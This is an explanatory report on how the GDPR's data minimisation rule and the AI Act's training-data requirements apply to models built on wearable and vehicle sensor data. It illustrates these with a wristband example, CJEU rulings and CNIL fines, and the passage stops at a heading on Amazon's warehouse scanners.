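# Data minimisation for personal sensor data under the EU AI Act and the GDPR

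## Sensor data and the rule against collecting more than is needed

Data minimisation is the rule in European Union law that an organisation may process only personal data that suit its purpose, and no more of them than that purpose requires. It comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which became enforceable in May 2018, and it applies to companies that train AI models on personal data recorded by wristbands, phones, cars or homes. A newer law, the AI Act, requires developers of riskier AI systems, among other duties, to train on data that represent the system's future users well enough. Anyone who builds a model from sensor data may therefore have to show that the same dataset holds no more personal data than necessary but enough to represent those users.

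The minimisation rule is easier to apply to a form than to sensor readings, because each field in a form has a name and a known use, and can be removed without affecting the others. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, gives an example in its *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020). A bookshop starts selling online with a standard contact form in which every field is mandatory. The shop does not need the date of birth or phone number of a customer who pays up front, or the address of someone who downloads an e-book. The owner therefore makes those fields optional or removes them, and sets up a separate form for e-books.

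### From a wristband to a model

A wristband might have an accelerometer, which measures acceleration along three axes, and a pulse sensor, which shines light into the skin and measures how much comes back. That amount varies with each heartbeat. Each stream of readings is a channel, so this band has four, one for each axis and one for the pulse sensor. The sampling rate is the number of readings a channel records per second, in hertz (Hz). *An Overview of Human Activity Recognition Using Wearable Sensors* (Liu, Ramli and colleagues, 2021) describes a project with intensive-care patients that used accelerometers at 32 Hz. At that rate, and with the pulse sensor at, say, 64 Hz, the band records 160 readings a second and nearly 14 million a day.

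A single reading means almost nothing, so the developer divides the stream into windows, often one to thirty seconds long, which the model classifies one at a time. A window should be long enough to capture an activity but short enough that it probably contains only one. A ten-second window from this band holds 1,600 readings. The developer uses these readings to compute features, the quantities that the model takes as input. Examples are the mean and variance of the acceleration and its peak frequency, which follows the rhythm of the steps when a person walks. Three such features for each axis, plus the heart rate, reduce the 1,600 readings to ten numbers. Some models skip this step and use the raw channels as their features.

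Each window also needs a label recording what the wearer was doing. In the intensive-care project, a medical expert labelled the recordings minute by minute, but patients finished some activities, such as shifting position, in under 20 seconds, so part of the minute carried the wrong label. Liu and colleagues split every minute into overlapping windows, had the model classify each one and took the majority vote, which raised accuracy by about 4%. A second accelerometer on the body also helped compensate for the wrong labels. The developers could therefore address the labelling problem with better processing or with more data from the patient. Developers who have to justify what they collect will often face the same choice.

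Finally, the developer divides the labelled windows into a training set to fit the model, a validation set to compare versions, and a test set for the final check. If the results are poor, the developer tries other features or another kind of model. Once the product is on sale, the device splits each new wearer's signal into windows in the same way and computes the same features. Every later user therefore has to supply data from each channel the model relied on in training.

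### Why "needed" is hard to pin down for a signal

A wristband that detects falls must record continuously, because a fall lasts only a second or two and could happen at any time. It therefore also collects data while its wearer sleeps, works or is ill.

Nearly every channel is also a little useful for nearly every task. Accelerometers suit walking and jumping, gyroscopes (which measure rotation) suit turning, and an electrocardiogram helps to tell light exercise from hard. Liu and colleagues consider one type of sensor inadequate for the many activities that mix these movements, and note that more sensors generally bring more diverse data and better models. A developer can therefore almost always argue honestly that one more channel would help. When Liu and colleagues wrote, there was no systematic comparison of the number, type and placement of sensors across a wide range of activities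 and diseases to settle the question, and clinicians often chose the position from experience.

The same signal can also reveal information unrelated to the task. In their other project, Liu and colleagues strapped a smartphone to the lower back of children aged 3 to 13 and recorded acceleration at 30 Hz. Their models separated children with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a genetic muscle disease, from healthy children with over 91% accuracy on a six-minute walk. The children did set exercises with the phone in a fixed position, so the figure does not apply to a phone loose in a pocket. Still, an ordinary phone sensor at a modest sampling rate captured enough information for a diagnosis, which seems at odds with the paper's remark that wearable sensors avoid the severe privacy problems of cameras. Movement and pulse also differ between healthy people, so a second model may be able to identify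 the person from the data. The data's identifiability is how accurately a model can do this, and a developer can measure it.

Another EDPB example is closer to this situation than the bookshop. A transport company wants statistics on routes, and passengers scan their tickets at each entry and exit. The company finds that in thinly populated areas, the trips linked to one ticket can identify the passenger. It can still produce its statistics after it stops storing the ticket identifier, keeps only separate trips, and removes the beginning and end of the route where a single trip could still identify someone.

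### Adequate, relevant, necessary

Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose of the processing. "Adequate" means that the organisation must have enough data for its purpose. The UK regulator, the ICO, which applies the same wording in British law, tells organisations to identify the minimum amount of personal data they need and hold no more than that, but it also treats having too little data for the purpose as a failing. A company that trained a fall detector for older people on data from a dozen healthy students might well fail this requirement, however little data it collected. "Relevant" requires a connection between the data and the purpose, which the EDPB expects the organisation to be able to demonstrate. "Limited to what is necessary" rules out collecting personal data if the organisation could reasonably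 achieve its purpose with less data, coarser data or no personal data at all. How much this allows depends a good deal on how strictly a court reads "necessary".

Thomas Helbing's *Data Minimization (Article 5(1)(c) GDPR)* explains that the principle sets no absolute upper limit on volume and instead requires a review geared to the purpose. Ten thousand hours of recordings can therefore be lawful in one project when ten hours are unlawful in another. Much depends on how the company words its purpose. "Detecting falls in people over 70" rules out some channels, while "improving our health products" rules out hardly anything, which is one reason the GDPR separately requires purposes to be specified and explicit. Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019) point out in *The European Union general data protection regulation* that the principles of Article 5 continue to apply after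 a person has consented, so a company cannot avoid the rule by asking permission.

Article 25(1) of the GDPR, on data protection by design, requires the controller (whoever decides why and how personal data is processed) to build in suitable measures for data minimisation when it chooses its methods, and to keep them working once processing has begun. Article 25(2), on data protection by default, requires settings under which only the necessary data is processed. This applies to the amount of data, the extent of the processing, the storage period and the number of people with access. The EDPB interprets "amount" to include the level of detail as well as the volume, so the controller must not collect more detailed data where less granular data is sufficient. The rule therefore also applies to a sensor's sampling rate.

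The EDPB expects controllers to show that their measures work, through a measured indicator or a reasoned explanation. It does not prescribe a particular technique, and it describes its own examples as non-binding. Cost may influence which measure a controller picks, but it does not excuse having none. A measure can become inadequate as technology improves, so a company that needed raw signals five years ago may have to reassess whether it still does. A controller that uses third-party software has to switch off functions that lack a legal basis, which would include a sensor maker's app uploading every channel by default.

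### Who carries the duty

A company that trains a model for its own use is the controller for both the training and the later processing that its design choices determine. When a company hires an outside developer, who counts as the controller depends on how much freedom the developer has. The textbook chapter *Designing and Developing AI Technologies* gives the example of a toy company that hires a hospital to build a diagnostic system. If the hospital decides for itself what data the training needs, it is the controller. If it only carries out detailed instructions under a proper contract, it is a processor acting on the toy company's behalf. If the two set the specifications together, they may be joint controllers.

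The AI Act uses a different role, the provider, which is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A wristband maker that trains its own model and sells the product is usually both controller and provider, but the roles can fall to different parties. If the maker sells bands to a care home that alone decides why and how to monitor its residents, the care home is the controller of the residents' data, even though the maker has already fixed which channels the model requires. Article 25 of the GDPR does not directly address such producers. The GDPR only encourages them to design products that let their customers comply, so the care home has to ask about channels and sampling rates before it buys.

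### When readings are personal data, and when they are health data

The GDPR applies to information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. According to PANELFIT's *The GDPR Main Concepts*, information can relate to someone through any one of its content, its purpose or its result. Acceleration data from a wrist sensor relates to the wearer through its content. A thermostat log describes a room, but it relates to the tenant once a landlord consults it to find out when the tenant is away. The Article 29 Working Party, the advisory body that preceded the EDPB, adopted its *Opinion 8/2014 on the Recent Developments on the Internet of Things* (2014) under the older data protection directive. Proskauer's *European DPAs Give Privacy Recommendations to Stakeholders Regarding the Internet of Things* (2014) reports that the Working Party considered data from devices personal because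 they may reveal the life pattern of a specific person. Deleting the wearer's name changes little while the company can still trace a recording through a serial number or a user account.

The GDPR gives extra protection to special category data, which includes health data and biometric data used to identify a person uniquely. A band processes such biometric data if it unlocks a door by recognising its wearer's gait. It is less clear whether a band that only counts steps processes health data. Inside Privacy's *Article 29 Working Party Clarifies Scope of Health Data* lists three things that the Working Party counted as health data in 2015: plainly medical data, conclusions about a person's health status or risk, and raw sensor data that can be used, alone or with other data, to draw such a conclusion. The Working Party also warned that low-impact raw data "can quickly change into health data"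 (quoted in Out-Law News, 2015).

Read literally, the Working Party's inclusion of raw sensor data would cover almost any long accelerometer recording, given what the muscular dystrophy project extracted from a six-minute walk. A narrower reading would consider what the company intends to infer, or could realistically infer. The Working Party's advice was never binding and predates the GDPR, so it does not settle which reading is right. A company may train on ordinary personal data if it has a legitimate interest that outweighs the effect on the people concerned, but *Designing and Developing AI Technologies* notes that the GDPR offers no such general ground for special category data. The company would usually need explicit consent. Dropping the pulse channel, or storing step counts instead of raw acceleration, can therefore affect the legal basis as well as the amount of data.

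### The AI Act and recital 69

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026. It bans a few practices, and its main duties apply to high-risk systems. Broadly, an AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that needs an outside safety assessment under listed EU laws, or if it is intended for one of the sensitive uses listed in an annex to the Act. A fall detector sold as a medical device may be high-risk, but a step counter for joggers probably is not. Article 10 requires the training data of high-risk systems to be relevant and sufficiently representative. The GDPR applies to both the fall detector and the step counter, and Article 2(7) of the Act leaves it unchanged, with exceptions for certain bias checks and for supervised test environments.

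The Act's explicit mention of data minimisation is in recital 69, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles. The European Commission's *Recital 69* page states that the principles of data minimisation and of data protection by design and by default apply "as set out in Union data protection law" when personal data are processed. In *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended text, the phrase "data minimisation" does not appear in Articles 1 to 35, which contain the definitions, the data rules and the main duties of providers and deployers.

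Recitals are not binding on their own, but authorities and courts use them to interpret the articles, as the information site *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. That matters little for recital 69, which refers to a duty that is already binding under the GDPR. The recital adds a list of possible measures: anonymisation, encryption, and technology that brings the algorithm to the data, which allows training without transmitting or copying the raw data. It also leaves the Act's data governance requirements intact, so a provider cannot justify an unrepresentative dataset by pointing to its small size.

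### The choices that fix how much is collected

For a developer, the rule comes down to seven choices. The figures below continue the example of the wristband.

| Choice | In the example | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Channels | Three axes of acceleration, one pulse signal | Which facts about the wearer the data can disclose |
| Sampling rate | 32 Hz and 64 Hz | How fine the detail is |
| People | 50 volunteers | How many people are exposed, and whom the data represent |
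| Hours per person | 100 | How much of daily life the recording covers |
| Labels | One activity per window | What further records the annotators need, such as video or a diary |
| Place of processing | Band, phone or company server | Who can reach the raw readings |
| Retention | Until the final test, or for years | How long readings, features and labels stay at risk |

The number of readings equals the number of people, times the hours per person, times 3,600 seconds, times the sum of the channels' sampling rates. Here that is 50 × 100 × 3,600 × 160, or 2.88 billion. Halving the accelerometer's rate removes 30% of the readings, and dropping the pulse channel removes 40%. Dropping the pulse channel also protects the wearer more, because it removes the direct record of the heart, whereas acceleration at 16 Hz still captures the rhythm of a walk, at roughly two steps a second.

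The Working Party's 2014 advice on retention, as Van Eecke and De Bruyn (2014) summarise it, was to delete raw data as soon as the required data had been extracted. For the wristband, that would mean keeping ten numbers per window and discarding the 1,600 readings behind them. But the developer could not then compute different features if the first model performed poorly. Labelling raises a separate problem, because a video that annotators use to mark the falls may show more of a volunteer's home and family than all the readings from the band.

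## What the AI Act asks of training data

The GDPR governs all seven of these choices whenever a sensor product records personal data. If the product is a high-risk system, Article 10 of the AI Act also applies to its training data, but for a different reason. A model trained on poor or unbalanced data may work badly for some of the people who rely on it.

The current version of Article 10 dates from July 2026, when the European Parliament and Council adopted the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744). The regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems, clarified what counts as a safety component, and moved the rules on using special category data to look for bias from Article 10 into a new Article 4a. It did not change the 2024 requirements for the datasets themselves, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows.

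### What Article 10 requires

Paragraph 2 deals with the provider's working methods. The provider needs data governance practices that suit the system's intended purpose, and they must cover:

- the design choices
- how and where the provider obtained the data and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection
- preparation, such as labelling, cleaning and aggregation
- assumptions about what the data measure and represent
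- the availability, quantity and suitability of the datasets needed
- possible biases, and measures against them
- gaps in the data that prevent compliance, and ways to address them

For a wristband, the design choices would include the channels and their sampling rates. Assumptions matter with sensors because the readings usually stand in for something else. A provider that uses a fast pulse to infer anxiety assumes that the wearer has not just climbed the stairs, and it has to state assumptions of this kind. It also has to assess how much data it needs, but the article gives no minimum number of people or hours and no method for calculating one.

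Under paragraphs 3 and 4, training, validation and test data must be relevant to the system's purpose, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. Their statistical properties must suit the groups of people for whom the provider intends the system. As far as the purpose requires, the data must also reflect the place and context in which customers will use the system and how people behave there. Recordings of students on a treadmill would be a weak basis for a band meant for care-home residents with walking frames. The provider can combine several datasets to meet these criteria, so it may be able to fill a gap with existing recordings of older people instead of recruiting its own participants.

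The qualifiers "sufficiently" and "best extent possible" were added after the Commission's 2021 proposal. That proposal, discussed in Winau (2023), *Areas of Tension in the Application of AI and Data Protection Law*, required data to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete. Martin Ebers and other legal scholars called those requirements technically unfeasible. The adopted wording is more realistic, but the Act's list of definitions includes neither "representative" nor "complete". A recording from a wearable sensor is never literally complete, if only because people take the device off to charge it. A sensible interpretation is that the data should cover the situations that matter for the system's purpose.

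Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development from the AI Act until a system goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A provider can therefore experiment with a poor dataset without breaching Article 10, but breaches it by selling a high-risk system developed on that dataset. The GDPR still applies from the first recording.

### Which sensor products it covers

An AI system can count as high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, under the safety laws listed in Annex I, if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment, which in most cases means that an outside body checks the product before sale. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, such as emotion recognition and the management of workers.

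The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply both routes to specific products. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The firm still expects national authorities to follow them. The draft appeared in May, before the amendments, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

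| Product | Classification | Does Article 10 apply? | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wearable medical device | High-risk if it needs a third-party assessment | Yes, unless the Commission limits it | 2 August 2028 |
| Watch that infers mood | High-risk (Annex III, biometrics) | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Band that rates workers | High-risk (Annex III, employment) | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Drowsiness monitor built into a car | Probably high-risk, as a safety component | Not directly | Depends on vehicle law |
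| Ordinary fitness tracker | Not high-risk | No | – |

Annex I includes the EU's medical device law, under which a medical wearable's risk class determines whether it needs an outside assessment. If it does, Article 10 applies in principle. However, the amended Act requires the European Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where it will limit Articles 9 to 15 because product law already gives equivalent or better protection. A medical wearable can also be high-risk under Annex III. One of the Commission's examples is a system that captures patients' gait, infers their health from it and sorts them into early or advanced stages of a disease. A product based on the muscular dystrophy project might well count as high-risk too.

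The mood watch, also among the Commission's examples, is high-risk even if only the wearer sees the result. Heart rate can count as biometric data under the AI Act because the Act's definition, unlike the GDPR's, does not require that the data can identify someone uniquely. Recital 18 of the Act classes pain and fatigue as physical states rather than emotions, so a watch that only reports tiredness is not an emotion recognition system. Stress, which many watches report, is not among the recital's examples of either. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems from the high-risk category if they pose no significant risk, but never if they profile people, and a watch that evaluates its wearer's moods almost certainly does. Article 5 bans systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, unless they serve medical or safety reasons.

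For workers, whether a system is high-risk depends on what the employer is meant to do with the data. A warehouse could use the same band, with the same channels and sampling rates, to warn staff of heat exhaustion or to rank them by speed. According to the European Commission, a system that measures heart rate, muscle movement or fatigue may be high-risk if its purpose is to monitor or evaluate performance, but not if its purpose is purely medical or safety-related. A system that supports workers in their tasks is also not high-risk, provided that it alerts only the worker and is not used to push for more output. Annex III uses the words "monitor and evaluate", but the Commission considers either one sufficient, so the category covers more products than it would under a literal reading.

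The draft guidelines list drowsiness detection in cars as not high-risk because fatigue is not an emotion, but that reasoning only covers Annex III. A system meant to prevent accidents also fits the definition of a safety component, and elsewhere in the draft the European Commission treats lane assistance as one. Vehicle type-approval, the procedure by which authorities clear a car model for sale, falls under Section B of Annex I. Article 2(2) exempts high-risk products in that section from most of the Act, including Article 10. The European Parliament and Council expect the sectoral laws to incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course". Until then, of the two laws, only the GDPR directly governs the carmaker's training data. A haulage firm's system that used the same camera footage to score drivers would fall under Annex III, like any other worker monitoring.

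An ordinary fitness tracker is not high-risk, although its wireless connection brings it under the Annex I law on radio equipment. Counting steps serves no safety function, and since July an outside assessment required only because of radio interference no longer counts towards high-risk status. The European Commission reaches a similar result for a smart thermostat that learns a household's routines, because a failure would normally cause only discomfort or higher bills. Neither product's maker has a duty under Article 10, but data minimisation applies to both makers in full. If the tracker's maker later added a mood score, the tracker would become high-risk.

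### When the duties begin

Article 10 does not yet apply to any product. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the systems in Annex III, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament and Council therefore moved the date to 2 December 2027 for these stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. On the plain wording, a medical wearable that also sorts patients by gait would have to meet the December 2027 date.

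Existing products also get a grace period. A company that lawfully sells the first unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. The recital explaining this does not mention retraining, so it is unclear whether an update based on new recordings would count as such a change.

The GDPR's data minimisation duty applies in the meantime. A company that records volunteers now for a product due in 2028 must justify how much data it collects, partly by reference to a duty in Article 10 of the AI Act that does not bind it yet.

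### Where the two laws pull apart

Winau examines the conflict using the example of a system that selects job applicants. The terms "representative" and "complete" concern the quantity of data as well as its quality, so they give the provider reason to collect more records and more detail about people, perhaps including special category data. Data minimisation favours fewer and less intrusive records. The two do not always conflict, because a smaller dataset sometimes produces a more accurate model. Winau therefore looks for the conflict in particular processing operations rather than between the laws in general.

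Suppose a company is developing the mood watch for adults throughout the EU. It plans to record 200 volunteers from one city, most of them under 40, day and night for two weeks each. It will use the four channels of the wristband described earlier and ask the volunteers several times a day how they feel. The developers would like to add 100 volunteers over 60 from other countries, ten more weeks of recording for everyone, and a microphone. There is a case for each addition, since the European Commission notes that the expression of emotions varies between cultures, between situations and even within one person.

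### Article 10 as the measure of what is necessary

One way to reconcile the laws is to let Article 10 determine how much data is "necessary" under the GDPR. The minimisation rule measures necessity against the purpose, which here is to train a high-risk system that the company can lawfully sell. The company cannot lawfully sell a system developed on data that falls short of Article 10, so any data Article 10 requires must be necessary. The AI Act is also the later and more specific law, and it would be strange for one EU law to require a company to hold data that another forbids. Winau accepts much of this argument, and describes the reference to purpose as a "gateway" for considerations specific to AI.

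Article 10 gives the company a good argument for including the older volunteers, because the watch is meant for adults throughout the EU and 200 mostly young people from one city do not represent them. The argument is much weaker for the extra weeks and the microphone. Article 10 does not specify a number of hours or list channels, so the company would have to rely on general words such as "complete", or on the separate requirement in Article 15 for an appropriate level of accuracy. Since nearly every channel helps a little, that reasoning could justify adding almost any of them. The company also writes the intended purpose itself, and a more ambitious purpose would justify more data.

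Article 9 partly limits how much data a provider can justify collecting, because it requires the provider to define metrics and thresholds in advance and test the system against them. Once the watch meets suitable thresholds for every group of intended users, the company can hardly claim that Article 10 obliges it to collect more data.

### The GDPR as a ceiling

The opposite view is that the GDPR limits what Article 10 can require. The best support for this is Article 2(7), which leaves the GDPR unchanged except for bias checks and supervised test environments. If Article 10 could raise the amount of personal data that the GDPR allows, one would expect Article 2(7) to list it as an exception. The qualifiers also fit this view, because a duty to have data that are complete "to the best extent possible" can be subject to a legal limit if "possible" includes what is legally possible. The two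 exceptions are not conclusive evidence, however, because they mainly concern whether a provider may use certain data at all, not how much it may use.

Data minimisation is most effective at limiting use of the microphone. If the watch can reach its thresholds with pulse and acceleration alone, the company does not need to record conversations, which would include people who never volunteered. The GDPR can also rule out data that the company does need. Recordings that count as health data will usually require explicit consent, so the company cannot include an older person who refuses, even if the dataset has too few people of that age.

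The GDPR sets no numerical limit on recruitment, and a dataset without older people might itself be inadequate. Lawyers disagree about this last point. Winau reports that Michèle Finck and Asia Biega have argued that adequacy can call for more personal data where the overall purpose makes that appropriate. Winau replies that adequacy concerns the data in a specified operation, not other data the controller could have collected. On either view, a company that cannot lawfully obtain recordings of older people still cannot sell the watch for all adults. It would have to limit the intended purpose to the groups its data represent, or find suitable data elsewhere.

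### Balancing case by case

Winau argues that each law must be interpreted with the other in mind, and that any remaining conflict must be resolved by balancing the rights involved case by case. Both laws are based on fundamental rights. A small dataset serves the right to data protection, while a large one may serve the right to non-discrimination and the provider's freedom to conduct a business. Proportionality is a basic principle of EU law, and Winau doubts that a general technical standard could replace it.

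This approach is most helpful in deciding whether to collect the extra weeks of data. Suppose they would raise the share of moods the watch recognises correctly from 70% to 71%. The company would have to weigh that gain against collecting ten more weeks of heart readings and mood reports from 200 people, and would probably decide not to collect them. It could also record more people for less time. The original plan records 200 people for two weeks (336 hours) each, which yields 67,200 hours. If the company added the 100 older volunteers but recorded everyone for only one week, it would have 50,400 hours, a quarter less, from a more representative group. However, it would also collect data from 100 more people and might miss some of the variation in each person's moods. Neither law specifies which of these effects matters more.

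The main weakness of balancing is that two careful companies could reach opposite results from the same figures. Winau concedes that the law can at most set criteria for the weighing, and wanted legislators to supply some, or at least to coordinate technical standards bodies with the EDPB. The GDPR's wording is a further difficulty, because its rule on legitimate interests explicitly requires a comparison of interests, while Article 5(1)(c) simply limits data to what is necessary. A strict reader would drop the ten weeks of extra recording as soon as the watch met its thresholds without them, however cheap or harmless they were.

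### What the text settles

Winau criticised the 2021 proposal because its articles did not address its relationship with the GDPR. Article 2(7) of the adopted Act does address it, which rules out the extreme versions of the first two views. A provider cannot use Article 10 to justify keeping data that the GDPR forbids, or data minimisation to justify selling a high-risk system trained on unrepresentative data. If it cannot satisfy both laws, it has to change the dataset, the product or the intended purpose.

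The AI Act's requirements can also overlap considerably with the GDPR's data minimisation principle. Article 10(2)(e) requires an assessment of the datasets "that are needed", including their quantity, and a provider could use much of the same analysis to show that it collects no more data than necessary. For the mood watch, the analysis would have to justify the older volunteers, the extra weeks and the microphone separately, because a good reason for including one does not justify the others.

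Neither law specifies how large an improvement must be before the additional data count as necessary. For special category data in bias checks, Article 4a sets a stricter test, "strictly necessary", and attaches conditions. For all other training data, the answer depends on how courts and data protection authorities interpret "necessary" in the GDPR.

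## How courts and regulators decide what is necessary

The GDPR limits personal data to what is "necessary" but does not define the word. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interprets it for all member states, and national courts and data protection authorities apply that interpretation to particular companies. Two recent CJEU rulings on data minimisation concern train tickets and online advertising. The French data protection authority, CNIL, has dealt with devices more like a wristband, fining companies over how often their vehicles recorded a location and over what they calculated from handheld scanner data.

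### The test in four steps

Article 5(1)(c) and the CJEU's case law together lead to a test with four steps:

1. State the purpose precisely enough that an outsider could tell whether the processing has achieved it.
2. Check whether each item of data contributes to that purpose. With sensor data, an item can be a channel, a higher sampling rate, another group of people or an extra week of recording.
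3. Look for a less intrusive way to achieve the purpose about as well. If there is one, the data is not necessary.
4. Weigh the benefit of the remaining data against the intrusion.

Suppose a company wants to add a pulse channel to a wristband that detects falls from acceleration. The channel could well help, because a person's heart rate may jump after a fall. To test this, the company trains one model with the pulse data and one without. If both detect the same share of falls with the same number of false alarms, acceleration alone is enough and the company has to leave out the pulse channel. If the pulse data does help, the company still has to check whether it could get the same gain another way. It might compute better features from the acceleration, or add an air pressure sensor, which registers that the wrist has dropped but reveals little about the wearer's health. The company has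 to weigh the additional falls detected against a continuous record of the wearer's pulse only if these alternatives fail.

The company can settle much of this by measurement. Wording the purpose and weighing the result require judgement, and most of the disagreement is about those two steps.

### How the purpose fixes the answer

A narrow purpose rules out more data than a broad one, as the earlier comparison of fall detection with product improvement suggested. The table shows both purposes applied to the same data.

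| Data | "Detect falls in people over 70" | "Improve our products" |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Needed, at the lowest sampling rate that works as well | Useful at any rate |
| Pulse | Needed only if acceleration is not enough | Useful for fitness, sleep and stress features |
| Location | Not needed to detect a fall | Useful for mapping runs |
| Recordings of people in their twenties | Hard to justify, except perhaps for staged falls that would endanger older people | Useful, because they are customers too |
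| When collection can stop | When the detector meets its targets | Never, because any product can be better |

A broad purpose makes it almost pointless to look for a less intrusive means, because a smaller dataset can be as good as a larger one for reaching a fixed target, but hardly for "improving" something without limit. A company with several purposes therefore has to separate them and test whether the data are necessary for each. For example, location might be necessary for sending help to someone who has fallen, but that would justify recording one position at the time of the alarm, not a log of the wearer's day.

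CNIL's recommendation on connected vehicles, *Utilisation des données de localisation des véhicules connectés* (2026), requires companies to fix the purpose when they define the project and to word it so that people can understand it. CNIL gives specific advice on product improvement as a purpose, as it does on breakdown assistance and theft, and describes it as identifying what could be better in the equipment or the service. A rental company needs the renter's consent to collect location data for this purpose, but under the EU's ePrivacy rules on reading data from connected devices, it would not need consent for data strictly necessary to a service that the renter had expressly requested. The wording of the purpose can therefore determine whether the company needs consent and how much data it may collect.

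### Two rulings of the Court of Justice

In *Mousse contre Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL)* (2025), the CJEU considered an online form in which SNCF Connect, which sells French rail tickets, made every customer choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame". An association called Mousse complained to CNIL, which saw no breach, partly because companies commonly address their customers by title. Mousse then took the case to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which asked the CJEU how to interpret "necessary".

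SNCF Connect wanted customers' titles so that it could personalise its messages. The CJEU said the company could use a greeting that does not depend on gender, and that a customer who ticked the wrong box would apparently still get the same journey. Data is necessary to a contract only if it is "objectively indispensable", according to the court's press release, *GDPR and rail transport* (2025). Being useful or mentioned in the contract is not enough. The company could also try to rely on its legitimate interests, but the data must be strictly necessary for those too, and customers' names seemed sufficient for personalised messages. The CJEU refused to take social custom into account.

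SNCF Connect also argued that it needed to know customers' gender for night trains with single-gender carriages and for assisting disabled passengers. The CJEU held that this could not justify asking everyone, because the company could ask only the customers who wanted those services. By the same reasoning, a wristband maker that offers an optional alert for irregular heartbeats cannot use the alert to justify recording every wearer's pulse. In a training study, the maker could limit pulse recording to the volunteers who help to develop the alert.

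The law firm Taylor Wessing concludes in *ECJ tightens standards for the criteria of necessity* (2025) that companies in general must consider processing that is fundamentally different from what they had planned if it would achieve the same goal with less data. The firm adds that companies cannot rely on people's freedom to object later, because the right to object has no bearing on whether the data was necessary. A wristband maker therefore could not show that it needs users' data for training by letting them opt out.

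The CJEU was interpreting "necessary" in two of the GDPR's legal bases, contract and legitimate interests, on the assumption that customers had not consented. Volunteers in a sensor study usually have consented, so a developer training on their data does not need to show that the data is indispensable to a contract. The developer must still comply with Article 5(1)(c), which the court read together with those legal bases. The court also described data minimisation as an expression of the principle of proportionality, which supports Winau's argument for balancing.

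The other ruling, *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024), concerns Meta, which had placed hardly any limits on its data. Meta used small pieces of code on other companies' websites to record who visited them. According to the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch, it recorded Max Schrems's visits to sites that included some run by political parties and some aimed at gay readers, and he received matching advertisements. The CJEU held that a company breaches data minimisation if it targets advertisements using all the personal data it obtains, with no time limit and no distinction between types of data.

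Almost any fact about a person is of some use for targeted advertising, and the same is true of a purpose like "improve our products". The ruling therefore makes it harder to justify collecting everything by choosing a broad purpose. A company that stored every customer's raw signals indefinitely, in case a future model could use them, would be in a similar position to Meta.

It is less clear how far the ruling goes beyond such extreme cases. datenrecht.ch reads it as an outright ban on the practice, which the court imposed itself because the intrusion was so serious. The privacy group noyb, which Schrems founded, notes in *CJEU* (2024) that the court left the details to national courts. The CJEU did not specify how many months of data Meta could use, or which types. A sensor company that set deletion dates and treated pulse differently from step counts would avoid the practice that the court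 prohibited, but it would still have to justify each sensor channel and each retention period.

### When a position every 30 seconds is too often

CNIL has ruled directly on a sampling interval. Cityscoot, which rented out electric scooters, recorded each scooter's position every 30 seconds during a rental and, according to Digital Policy Alert, every 15 minutes when it was parked. The positions could reveal where customers went and every stop they made on the way. CNIL's *Geolocation of rental scooters* reports that the authority fined the company €125,000 in March 2023.

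Cityscoot gave four reasons for recording: traffic offences, customer complaints, help for riders who had fallen, and claims and thefts. CNIL examined them separately and found that none justified so much detail. Alerion Avocats' *Vehicle tracking* sets out the reasoning for three of these purposes:

- For traffic fines, Cityscoot tracked every scooter although it needed the data only when a customer contested a fine.
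- For thefts, it needed only the last known position.
- For accidents, it could rely on a call from the rider or on a signal from the scooter that it was leaning too far.

CNIL found a different kind of alternative in each case. The operator could take fewer readings to deal with theft, and record fewer people or fewer rides to deal with fines. For accidents, it could use a different sensor, since a tilt signal shows that a scooter has fallen without showing where it has been. Developers who think of minimisation only as lowering the sampling rate may miss the option of changing sensors.

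CNIL had reached a similar result for cars in July 2022. Conformally's *French Data Protection Authority (CNIL) UBEEQO International* reports that Ubeeqo, a car rental company, recorded a position every 500 metres. The company said it needed the data to monitor its fleet, find stolen cars and help customers after accidents, among other things, but CNIL again found that none of this justified such detail. At 60 km/h a car covers 500 metres in 30 seconds, so Ubeeqo tracked its customers about as closely as Cityscoot did. CNIL fined Ubeeqo €175,000. According to the EDPB's *Geolocalisation data*, the fine also covered an excessive storage period and a failure to inform customers properly. The Cityscoot fine likewise covered other breaches, including incomplete contracts with suppliers, so neither fine can be attributed to excessive sampling alone.

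One reading every 30 seconds is about 0.03 Hz, roughly a thousandth of the rate of the wristband's accelerometer. Whether recording is lawful depends on what the readings reveal and whether the purpose requires that detail, and there is evidently no general threshold in hertz above which it becomes unlawful. Positions recorded 30 seconds apart are enough to reconstruct a journey, whereas acceleration readings at the same interval would be useless for detecting falls and would reveal little about the wearer.

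Both companies were running a rental service, and neither defended its records as training data. If Cityscoot had been developing a model to recognise accidents from a scooter's movements, it might have had a better case for detailed recordings. It would still have had to explain why it needed them from every customer, not just from a group of test riders. CNIL believed that Cityscoot could offer an identical service with far less data, so it did not have to decide how much worse a service may become for the sake of privacy.

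### Amazon's warehouse scanners

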